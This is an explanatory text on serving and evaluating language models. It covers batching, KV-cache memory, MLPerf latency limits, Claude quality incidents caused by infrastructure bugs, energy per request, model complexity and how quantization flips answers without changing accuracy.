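Servers therefore combine requests into a batch and generate the next token for all of them in one step. Suppose a step takes 20 milliseconds for one request and 25 milliseconds for 32. One user alone gets 50 tokens a second. With 32 users, each gets 40 tokens a second, and the server produces 1,280 in total.

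Early systems kept a batch together until its longest answer was finished. If four answers have 10, 20, 30 and 100 tokens, the batch occupies four places for 100 steps, but only 160 of those 400 slots produce a token. In 2022, Gyeong-In Yu and colleagues published Orca, a system that can change the batch after every step, so a waiting request takes a finished one's place immediately. Engineers now call this continuous batching. For a model the size of GPT-3, Orca reached 36.9 times the throughput of an NVIDIA program at the same latency.

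### The memory each conversation takes

While generating an answer, the model uses a set of numbers it has computed for each earlier token. The server stores these in what engineers call the KV cache, short for keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again at every step. Consider a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, that stores each number in 2 bytes. It needs one key and one value per head, so each token takes

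2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

A request with a 5,000-token prompt and a 1,250-token answer takes about 2 GB of memory by the time it finishes. If the server has 100 GB left after loading the model, it can hold 48 such requests. If each takes 20 seconds, Little's law gives a maximum throughput of 48 ÷ 20, or 2.4 requests a second. A similar model with 64 key-value heads would need eight times as much memory per token, so only six requests would fit, and the server would handle 0.3 a second. This difference is the best argument for CRISP-ML(Q)'s view, because the model's developers choose the number of heads long before anyone builds the serving system.

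Serving software determines how much of the memory holds actual token data. A simple server reserves space for the longest answer it allows, because the length of an answer isn't known in advance. With a limit of 10,240 tokens, it would reserve 5 GB for each of these requests and fit only 20. In 2023, Woosuk Kwon and colleagues released vLLM, which adapts a method operating systems use to manage ordinary memory. It divides the cache into small blocks, for example of 16 tokens, assigns them as the answer grows and keeps a table of where each block is. Each request then leaves space for at most 15 tokens unused, or about 7.5 MB. Kwon and colleagues found that earlier systems used only 20% to 38% of their cache memory for actual token data. vLLM handled two to four times as many requests at the same latency, with the same models.

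Agents need even more memory because they carry a growing history from step to step. NVIDIA (2026) describes a set of recorded agent sessions in which the median prompt grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. For the model with 80 layers, this increases the memory needed for a single session from 10 GB to 66 GB.

Most of each new prompt repeats the previous one, so a server that keeps the cache can skip the part it has already processed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a speed test based on coding agents, reports that more than 95% of the needed cache was already stored. At that rate, a server given a 200,000-token prompt processes only about 10,000 tokens. This works only if the cache is still available to the machine that gets the request, so the software that distributes requests has to consider where the cache is stored as well as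 how busy each machine is.

### Throughput that arrives on time

A bigger batch raises throughput but slows the response to each user, so a high throughput figure may include many answers that arrive too late. Goodput counts only the requests that meet a response-time target. If server A finishes 20 requests a second, 60% of them on time, and server B finishes 15, 95% of them on time, their goodputs are 12 and about 14 requests a second, so B is better for anyone who needs that response time.

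For language models, the target usually covers both the time to the first token, which depends mainly on waiting and on reading the prompt, and the time per token after that. When one processor both reads prompts and generates answers, a long new prompt can delay the next token for every other request in the batch. DistServe, a 2024 system by Yinmin Zhong and colleagues, avoids this by using separate processors for the two phases. In one example, a processor that did both jobs could serve 1.6 requests a second within the targets, while one that only read prompts could handle 5.6 and one that only generated answers could handle 10. Two processors for prompts and one for answers served 10 requests a second, or 3.3 per processor, about twice the rate of the processor that did both jobs.

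### What MLPerf measures

MLPerf Inference is the best-known public test of serving speed. In its offline scenario, the system gets all the requests at once and has no response-time limit. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times and the system has to meet limits on latency. The interactive scenario is similar but has stricter limits. MLCommons (2026) lists these limits for two open language models in version 6.0 of the test, measured at the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of requests may exceed:

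| Model and scenario | Time to first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 3.0 seconds | 80 milliseconds |
| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 2.0 seconds | 15 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2.0 seconds | 80 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 seconds | 15 milliseconds |

At 80 milliseconds per token, a 1,250-token answer takes 100 seconds, which is slow but still faster than most people read. At 15 milliseconds per token, the same answer takes about 19 seconds.

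The limits can reduce throughput substantially. StorageReview reports that an NVIDIA system with 288 graphics processors running DeepSeek-R1 produced 2,494,310 tokens a second in the offline scenario and 1,555,110 in the server scenario, or 38% fewer. The loss varies by model. For GPT-OSS 120B, NVIDIA reports slightly higher throughput in the server scenario than offline, perhaps because it used different systems or settings for the two.

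A server could also gain speed by giving worse answers, so MLPerf sets minimum accuracy scores. A system that serves GPT-OSS 120B has to get at least 74.95% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, and meet similar targets in mathematics and programming. But the speed test uses a different task, summarizing medical articles with little reasoning, and a company could tune its system separately for each test. MLCommons therefore runs the science questions again at the speed-test settings. It also checks that the average answer length in the speed test is within 10% of a reference system's, because cutting answers short would make a system look faster.

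Much of the progress in these results comes from software. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports a 2.7-fold gain from software on the same hardware in version 6.0 (April 2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a further gain of up to 1.6-fold from NVIDIA's software improvements by September. These gains support Lewis and colleagues, because if a software update can make a model scale nearly three times as well, the model has no fixed scalability of its own.

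Some of the speed depends on how developers built the model, however. GPT-OSS 120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 includes a small extra part that guesses several tokens ahead. The main model checks the guesses in one step and keeps those before the first mistake. If each of three guesses has an independent 80% chance of being right, a step produces on average

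1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ ≈ 3 tokens

where the first 1 is the token that the main model adds itself. MLPerf allows this method in the interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1 but forbids companies to retrain the extra part or compress its parameters, so everyone competes with the same model.

MLPerf rankings are hard to interpret because companies choose which systems to enter. In version 6.1, AMD led the DeepSeek-R1 test in the offline and server scenarios with 512 processors, while NVIDIA entered 288 of its GB300 and GB200 processors. AMD's larger system was faster in total, but a buyer would need the figures per processor, per dollar or per unit of power. A 72-processor system with NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips was 95% faster than the GB300.

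A single throughput figure also describes only one level of load. MLCommons (2026) introduced a newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, that measures a system at several levels and plots total throughput against the speed each user gets. The chart includes only levels somebody has measured, because a smooth line between two points could hide a sudden jump in latency or a lack of memory. Version 1.0, from November 2026, uses agent tasks. NVIDIA compared two of its systems running Kimi K3, an open model, at points where each user got at least 50 tokens a second:

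| | GB300 | Vera Rubin (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 48 | 32 |
| Requests in progress | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second, per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 2.3 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The new system produced about 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt, the figure NVIDIA emphasizes, but its users could wait twice as long for an answer to begin. A company that needed the first token within three seconds would have to run the new system at a lighter load, where its advantage might be larger or smaller.

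### When serving makes the answers worse

A fault in the serving system can make a model's answers worse without any change to the model. In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had deteriorated, and the company traced this to three infrastructure bugs. The longest lasted from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew from August 29, according to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

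That bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected under 1% of the model's requests until a routine load-balancing change sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another bug, a configuration error, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code.

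The remaining bug involved the fast approximate method that Anthropic's servers used to find the most probable candidates for a model's next token. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a slight loss of efficiency.

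The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Its engineers had relied on benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups of users. A benchmark can easily miss a fault that affects a small share of requests, especially if the fault depends on which server receives a request or which other requests are in the same batch.

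In spring 2026, users again complained about Claude, but the causes were different. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline in quality to three changes in its products, mainly its coding agent, Claude Code. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

| Change | Aim | What happened | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorten very long waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | March 4 to April 7 |
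| Delete old reasoning once when a user returns after more than an hour | Make it faster and cheaper to resume | A bug deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive | March 26 to April 10 |
| Tell the model to keep final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 | Reduce wordiness | Scores fell 3% on one evaluation | April 16 to April 20 |

Only the deletion of reasoning involved a bug in the code. It also defeated its purpose, because each request no longer matched the stored cache and the server had to process more tokens again. This probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The lower reasoning effort worked as Anthropic intended. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, but users said they preferred better answers and would choose lower effort themselves for simple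 tasks.

The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when the company ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set for every change to the standing instructions in Claude Code, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

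Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement after the first incident that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The 2026 changes don't contradict this, since they applied at all times, regardless of load. But they show that a provider can trade some quality for speed without changing the model, so a model may give different results when tested through the programming interface than when used in a product.

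### How other people's requests change an answer

Even a server without bugs can give different answers to the same prompt depending on how many other people are using it. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can matter. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

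A model performs billions of additions per token, and the software often groups them differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the results. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these small differences can change which one ranks higher, and every later token is then based on different text.

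In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random token choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City." When the researchers made the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

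This consistency took extra time. With a smaller model, ordinary software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The consistent version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after the researchers improved part of it. For a chatbot, the delay is probably not worthwhile, since both ways of describing Feynman's birthplace are correct. It may be worthwhile when engineers need to reproduce a failure exactly or an auditor has to confirm what a system did.

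The differences can also affect measured accuracy. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model on the same questions, always choosing the most likely token, but varied the batch size and the type and number of processors. Accuracy varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers greatly reduced the variation because it makes rounding errors much smaller, but it takes more computation.

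## How much computing power and model complexity a task needs

The computing power a task needs depends on the model's size, the length of its outputs and the hardware it runs on. A model can use little of one resource but a lot of another, so a buyer has to know which resource will run out first. More computing power often improves accuracy, but not always. In a 2026 comparison of eight models for phone networks, the most accurate model also used the least energy.

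### Five measures of resource demand

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Additions and multiplications | Time the processor spends fetching data |
| Memory | Space for the parameters and working data | How often the model uses each parameter |
| Memory traffic | Data the processor fetches from memory | The arithmetic it then performs |
| Energy | Electricity, in joules or watt-hours (1 Wh is 3,600 joules) | Limits on time and memory |
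| Money | The price of hardware, electricity or a provider's service | Energy use, which prices reflect only loosely |

Consider a language model with 70 billion parameters that take up 2 bytes each. They need

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

of memory. To produce a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about

70 billion × 2 = 140 billion operations

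Looking back at earlier tokens adds some more. When the model serves a single user, the processor also has to fetch all 140 GB for every token. If the memory delivers 3.35 TB a second, this takes at least

140 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.042 seconds

so the user gets at most 24 tokens a second. A processor capable of 1,000 trillion operations a second could finish the arithmetic in 0.14 milliseconds, about 300 times faster. Halving the operations would therefore hardly shorten the wait, but halving the bytes would nearly halve it.

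If the server processes 300 users' requests as a batch, the requests share one fetch. The arithmetic then takes 300 × 0.14 = 42 milliseconds, as long as the fetch, so operations matter as much as memory traffic. The cost per token also falls. Suppose the hardware costs $6 an hour. One user at 24 tokens a second receives 86,400 tokens an hour, at about $69 per million. With 300 users at the same speed, a million tokens cost about 23 cents. Real servers are less efficient, partly because each conversation needs its own memory.

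### Green AI and its critics

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) argued in *Green AI* that researchers should judge new methods by efficiency as well as accuracy. They cited an estimate that the computation used to train leading models grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They sampled 60 papers from three major conferences and found that 75% to 90% at each aimed to improve accuracy. They worried about carbon emissions, and about students and smaller universities that could no longer afford to take part.

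They summarized the cost of a research result as

cost ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of experiments with different settings. Doubling all three makes a result eight times as expensive. One Google project trained more than 12,800 networks in its search for a good design. The gains also shrink, because accuracy often rises by equal steps only when a researcher multiplies the data or the model's size. If ten times as much data adds three points, the next three points take another tenfold increase.

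*Green AI* acknowledged that extra computation still improved results, though at a falling rate, and called such work valuable. Sutton makes a stronger claim, that general methods win by using more computation. Later events support his claim, since the models that now complete long software tasks took far more computation to train than any model available in 2019. A strict limit on computation would probably have delayed these models, but *Green AI* asked researchers to report how much computation they used and to give credit for efficient methods, which leaves others free to use more.

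The paper recommended the number of operations above all other measures because it is the same on any computer, while running time and electricity use depend on the hardware and emissions depend on the local power supply. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) replied that no single measure is enough, and compared three language-model designs to show why. An ordinary Transformer gives each layer its own parameters. A Universal Transformer uses the same parameters in every layer, so a version with 12 layers stores about a twelfth as many but performs just as many operations. A Switch Transformer stores a very large number of parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The Universal Transformer looked good when the researchers plotted quality against parameters, and the Switch Transformer looked good when they plotted it against operations or speed, so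 anyone could make either design look better by choosing which measure to report.

Even a fair comparison of how much training different methods need applies only to the target score the researchers chose. A method that reaches 80% accuracy in half the time another takes may never reach 85%. Dehghani and colleagues show a network that learned faster with one setting than with another but ended up less accurate.

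For a model in wide use, inference usually uses more energy than training. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) cites an Amazon Web Services report that attributes nearly 90% of a model's lifetime energy use to inference. The share depends on how people use the model. A company that constantly retrains its recommendation system on new data uses relatively more energy for training.

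### Parameters that wait their turn

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, like the Switch Transformer. Parts of the network consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the smaller number of active parameters determines how many operations each token takes.

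Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the energy that NVIDIA graphics processors used to run 46 models. The measurements included several open Qwen 3 models on reasoning problems:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 2 bytes each | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 64 GB | about 64 billion |
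| Qwen 3 30B A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 60 GB | about 6 billion |
| Qwen 3 235B A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 470 GB | about 44 billion |

The last two columns follow from the parameter counts. The 30B model performs about a tenth as many operations as the 32B model but used only 3.56 times less energy per token. The 235B model also performs fewer operations than the 32B model but used more energy, because it needs more processors to hold all its parameters. Estimating energy from operation counts alone would have overstated the 30B model's saving and wrongly predicted a saving for the 235B model.

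Adding processors can also reduce the energy used per token. In one test, a single processor running GPT-OSS 120B had room for only 64 requests at a time. Two processors could handle up to 2,048 and used less energy per token, because the larger batch kept them busier. Across the study, larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, but each user waited longer for each token.

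### The cost of a longer answer

A model can use far more energy when it reasons before answering, even with the same number of parameters. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one processor, with reasoning off for conversation and on for difficult problems.

| | Conversation | Problem solving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 requests | 128 requests | 0.25 |
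| Energy per token | 0.151 joules | 0.312 joules | 2.1 |
| Energy per answer | 95 joules | 2,192 joules | 23 |

Longer outputs explain an 11-fold increase. The rest arises because longer answers take up more memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch. The tasks differed as well as the reasoning setting, so the increase might be much smaller for a short question with reasoning switched on. Still, model size is the same in both columns, so a buyer who compares models by size alone would miss the difference.

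### Energy per request

Published energy figures for a single chatbot request differ partly because they include different things. Google's is the most detailed. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in the Gemini app in May 2025, about what a television uses in nine seconds.

| Part of the 0.24 Wh | Energy |
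|---|---|
| AI processors at work | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same computers | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for sudden demand | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |

The figure leaves out training, external networks and users' own devices. The researchers got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the AI processors in the tenth of data centers that used the least energy per prompt. In the plain-language summary *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) call this narrower figure optimistic and say it substantially underestimates the real footprint.

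Google found the median by ranking the models behind the app by average energy per prompt and taking the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The median describes a typical user better than a mean would, because a few prompts that use far more energy than the rest hardly affect it. For the same reason, multiplying it by the number of prompts could badly underestimate the app's total consumption. The median fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models.

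OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar number in June 2025, when he said that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted by Willison). Altman did not explain what this included, and an average is not directly comparable with a median.

Researchers at Microsoft estimated the energy from the power and speed of a busy server:

energy = server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second × data-center overhead

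Suppose a server draws 7 kilowatts and produces 2,000 tokens a second across all users, and overhead adds 20%. An answer of 300 tokens then takes 7,000 × 300 ÷ 2,000 × 1.2 = 1,260 joules, or 0.35 Wh. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) repeated this calculation 10,000 times with varying assumptions in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. For open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh for answers of about 300 tokens and 3.91 Wh for answers of about 5,000 tokens. They estimate that a service with a billion ordinary queries a day needs 0.7 gigawatt-hours daily, rising to 1.7 gigawatt-hours if a tenth of the queries are long.

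Some older figures are much higher because they don't account for batching. Oviedo and colleagues list two measurements of the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B, both with 2-byte parameters. It used 1.72 Wh per query when processing one request at a time and 0.08 Wh under production conditions. Both figures are correct for the conditions tested. Uptime Institute notes in its *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) that published benchmarks often assume very busy machines, whereas a company that runs its own server may leave it idle for long periods. Such a company could use far more energy per answer than Google does.

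The figures from Google and OpenAI are from mid-2025 and describe a single chatbot prompt. By late September 2026, no AI company had published how much energy its models use compared with one another, according to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, tried to make that comparison that month. It measured more than 20 open models, then used those that performed similarly to GPT and Claude models to estimate the energy those models use per token. Outsiders can't directly measure the energy use of Google's own chips, which run its Gemini models, so the group based its Gemini estimates on Google's published figure for its AI processors. For the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session. Top-tier models such as Claude Opus used nearly four times as much as light ones such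 as Claude Haiku. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, because the cheaper model used more energy in about one comparison in five. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* counts servers, idle capacity and cooling, but it assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so a model that writes longer answers than others would use more energy in practice than the comparison suggests.

### Matching complexity to the data

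A model's complexity is the range of patterns it can represent. A model that is too simple for its data underfits, and one that is too complex can overfit. If a model gets 30% of cases wrong in training and 31% in validation, it may be too simple, or the inputs may lack the information needed to predict the answer. If it gets 1% wrong in training and 20% in validation, it is overfitting.

Developers often measure a model's complexity by its number of parameters, but this can underestimate or overestimate it. A wave with one adjustable parameter, its frequency, can separate any number of suitably placed points into two classes in any way. A model with a huge number of parameters can behave like a simple one.

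Linear regression shows how. Suppose a developer has n examples and fits a formula with p parameters. The inputs are independent and follow bell curves, and each answer includes random noise with an average square of 1. Fitting this noise adds to the squared error on new cases by an average of

p ÷ (n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1

n ÷ (p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1

When there are more parameters than examples, many settings fit the data perfectly, and the second formula assumes that the developer picks the one with the smallest parameter values. For 100 examples:

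| Parameters | Average squared error in training | Error added on new cases by fitting noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 |

Up to 90 parameters, this is ordinary overfitting. A formula with about as many parameters as examples can match the noise only by giving some parameters extreme values. One with 1,000 parameters can spread the noise over many small values, which do little harm. The largest model isn't necessarily the best, though, because the table leaves out errors in learning the true pattern, which 100 examples can't fully determine when there are 1,000 parameters.

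As a model grows more complex, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern "double descent" in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found it in deep networks the same year, most clearly when some training labels were wrong. The pattern helps explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples can still predict well.

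Regularization limits complexity without removing parameters. The developer minimizes

training error + λ × sum of the squared parameters

where a larger λ keeps the parameters smaller. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated inputs on a suitable scale, p parameters then have the flexibility of only p ÷ (1 + λ). With λ = 4, 100 parameters act like 20.

Developers can't tell from a parameter count alone whether a model is too complex, so they have to compare candidates on validation data. CRISP-ML(Q) advises starting with a simple baseline, which makes this comparison more useful because developers can see how much each increase in size improves the results and how much more computing power it needs. The advice doesn't imply that the simple model will be the best choice.

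### Eight models for a phone network

A simple type of model performed best in a recent study of mobile networks. As a phone moves, the network has to transfer its connection from one cell to another. The phone reports signal strengths every 40 milliseconds, and the network transfers the connection when another cell has been stronger by a set margin for long enough. A model that predicts the transfer gives the network time to prepare, but only if the model finishes before the next report.

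*Energy and Latency First* (Bothe, Saffar and Varshney, 2026) tested eight models on simulated traffic in Santa Clara, California, with 100 devices, 21 cells and 596 transfers. Each model received the last eight reports and predicted whether a transfer would occur within the next eight. The models ran on a 36-core server processor and were scored by F1, which drops when a model misses transfers or raises false alarms.

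| Model | Parameters | F1 | Time within which 99% finish | Energy per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 16,317 | 0.974 | 0.38 ms | 4.9 millijoules |
| CNN-1D | 81,217 | 0.914 | 1.10 ms | 16.2 |
| Efficient-HO-v2 | 16,753 | 0.899 | 1.39 ms | 20.3 |
| MiniRocket | 9,996 | 0.872 | 1.47 ms | 44.6 |
| Transformer | 70,465 | 0.870 | 0.90 ms | 14.6 |
| LSTM | 57,665 | 0.785 | 0.73 ms | 11.7 |
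| Efficient-HO | 7,618 | 0.537 | 0.76 ms | 11.1 |
| catch22 with a linear formula | 462 | 0.371 | 1.98 ms | 46.9 |

LightGBM remained the best choice under the study's constraints, although the subtitle refers to constraints that "reverse" model selection. It was the most accurate and the fastest model and used the least energy, and every model met the deadline with plenty of time to spare. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have chosen LightGBM too, unless they considered only neural networks, as many researchers in this field do. The most accurate neural network, CNN-1D, used 3.3 times as much energy as LightGBM.

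Energy use matters more when choosing between weaker candidates. MiniRocket and the Transformer were almost equally accurate, but MiniRocket used three times as much energy. If each prediction used as much energy on a phone as on the server, running MiniRocket 25 times a second would by itself drain a 15 Wh battery in about 13 hours. The Transformer would take about 41 hours and LightGBM about five days. Parameter counts would have been a poor guide to speed, since the model with the fewest parameters was the slowest because it first has to compute 462 statistics from the signal.

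Bothe and colleagues also varied the size of Efficient-HO-v2. Its F1 rose from 0.814 with 1,921 parameters to 0.924 with 58,033, so the smaller versions were underfitting. Even the largest version did worse than LightGBM, so the type of model mattered more than its size. LightGBM scored 0.971 on the raw signal strengths, so hand-designed inputs were not the main reason for its lead. Tree models like LightGBM suit this task because the cellular network's rule is a simple comparison between cells and the sequence is short. They might not do as well on long or complicated signals.

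LightGBM's energy advantage over CNN-1D depends on whether the test includes idle time. LightGBM used 10.4 times less energy when the models ran without a break, but only 3.3 times less when the researchers added pauses and counted the idle processor's energy. A phone would pause after every prediction, but the test paused for only 10 milliseconds after every 50 predictions, so idle energy could reduce the advantage further. The researchers also estimated energy use from processor load instead of measuring it directly. A phone maker would need to repeat the test on its own chip before relying on the exact figures.

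## What compression changes that accuracy does not show

Developers can compress a trained model so that it needs less memory or computation to run. The compressed model often scores about the same as the original on a standard test, but some of the questions it gets right are different. It may also write longer answers, refuse fewer harmful requests or do worse in some languages.

There are three main compression methods. Quantization stores each weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. Pruning removes individual weights or whole parts of the network. Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher.

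### Rounding weights to fewer bits

Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Compressing a weight to four bits leaves only 2⁴ = 16 possible values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, there are 15 gaps between them, each 2 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.133 wide. Rounding a weight in that range to the nearest value moves it by at most half a gap, or 0.067. For example, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.333.

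| Bits | Values | Step | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

A few large weights make rounding worse for all the others. If one weight is 5 and the rest still lie between −1 and 1, the 16 values must cover a range of 6. Each step grows to 0.4, errors reach 0.2, and only six of the values fall between −1 and 1.

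Programs therefore divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale, so a large weight affects only its own group. If each group stores two 16-bit numbers, this adds half a bit per weight with groups of 64 and a full bit with groups of 32. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that 4-bit copies of three small chat models stayed closer to the originals with groups of 32 than with groups of 64.

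Quantization error also depends on where the values lie. If the weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, a scale centered on zero has to run from −1.2 to 1.2, so its steps are 20% larger than necessary. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) shows that this raises the average squared error by 44%, because the error grows with the square of the step size (1.2² = 1.44).

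### How answers change while the score stays the same

Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right. After compression, 50 of its right answers become wrong and 50 of its wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 75%, but 10% of the answers have changed between right and wrong. Researchers call these changes flips:

accuracy change = (wrong to right − right to wrong) ÷ questions

flip rate = (wrong to right + right to wrong) ÷ questions

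*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) measured flips in Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, comparing six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven tests. Accuracy differed by no more than 2%, but flip rates reached 13.6%. Only the scheme that stored the weights in 8 bits and left other calculations at 16 caused few flips. When the researchers pruned a Llama 2 model or removed its last layers, flips also rose steadily while accuracy hardly changed.

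Models are usually less sure of their wrong answers than their right ones, so small changes to the weights alter the wrong answers more often. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 13B, 14.6% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 6.0% of the right ones. If the original had 500 answers right and 500 wrong on a four-option exam, the copy would lose 30 right answers and change 73 wrong ones. Each changed wrong answer could move to any of three other options, one of which is correct, so about 24 of the 73 would become right by chance. Accuracy would therefore fall by only 0.6 points.

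Sometimes the gains and losses cancel almost exactly. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that chooses the better of two answers. Quantizing the model to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions, but 96 became right and 94 became wrong, so accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points. Flip rates can also be low. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers from a model that answers questions about pictures.

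Flips don't always mean a model has become worse. Dutta and colleagues call them a warning, and accept that accuracy may be enough when the test closely resembles the real task. For less similar tasks, they asked GPT-4 to grade written conversations on a ten-point scale. Compressed copies of Llama 2 70B scored 0.2 to 0.6 points below the original. Some compressed copies of smaller models scored slightly higher than their originals, probably because GPT-4's grades are noisy.

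### Which images pruned networks lose

Researchers had already found that compression has uneven effects in image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected unusually | Images with a new majority answer |
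|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights in 8 bits, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

An affected class is one whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. The test would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the result for 16 bits means little, but the one for 90% pruning is far too large to be chance. The last column counts the test images, out of 50,000, on which most compressed networks gave a different answer from most of the originals. Storing weights in 16 bits barely changes them, so many of these images were probably borderline cases where any small change could alter the answer.

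In a study with 85 people, 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects or have a wrong or inadequate label. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from images whose official label was doubtful. But pruned networks also lost more accuracy than the originals on artificially damaged photographs, a loss that the ordinary test would not show.

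### How few bits are too few

Most studies find almost no loss at 8 bits. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, measured average losses of 0.2 to 0.8 points. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), 8-bit copies of three small models stayed within 0.018 points of the originals' accuracy on 307,900 decisions, although 948 to 1,240 answers flipped in each direction.

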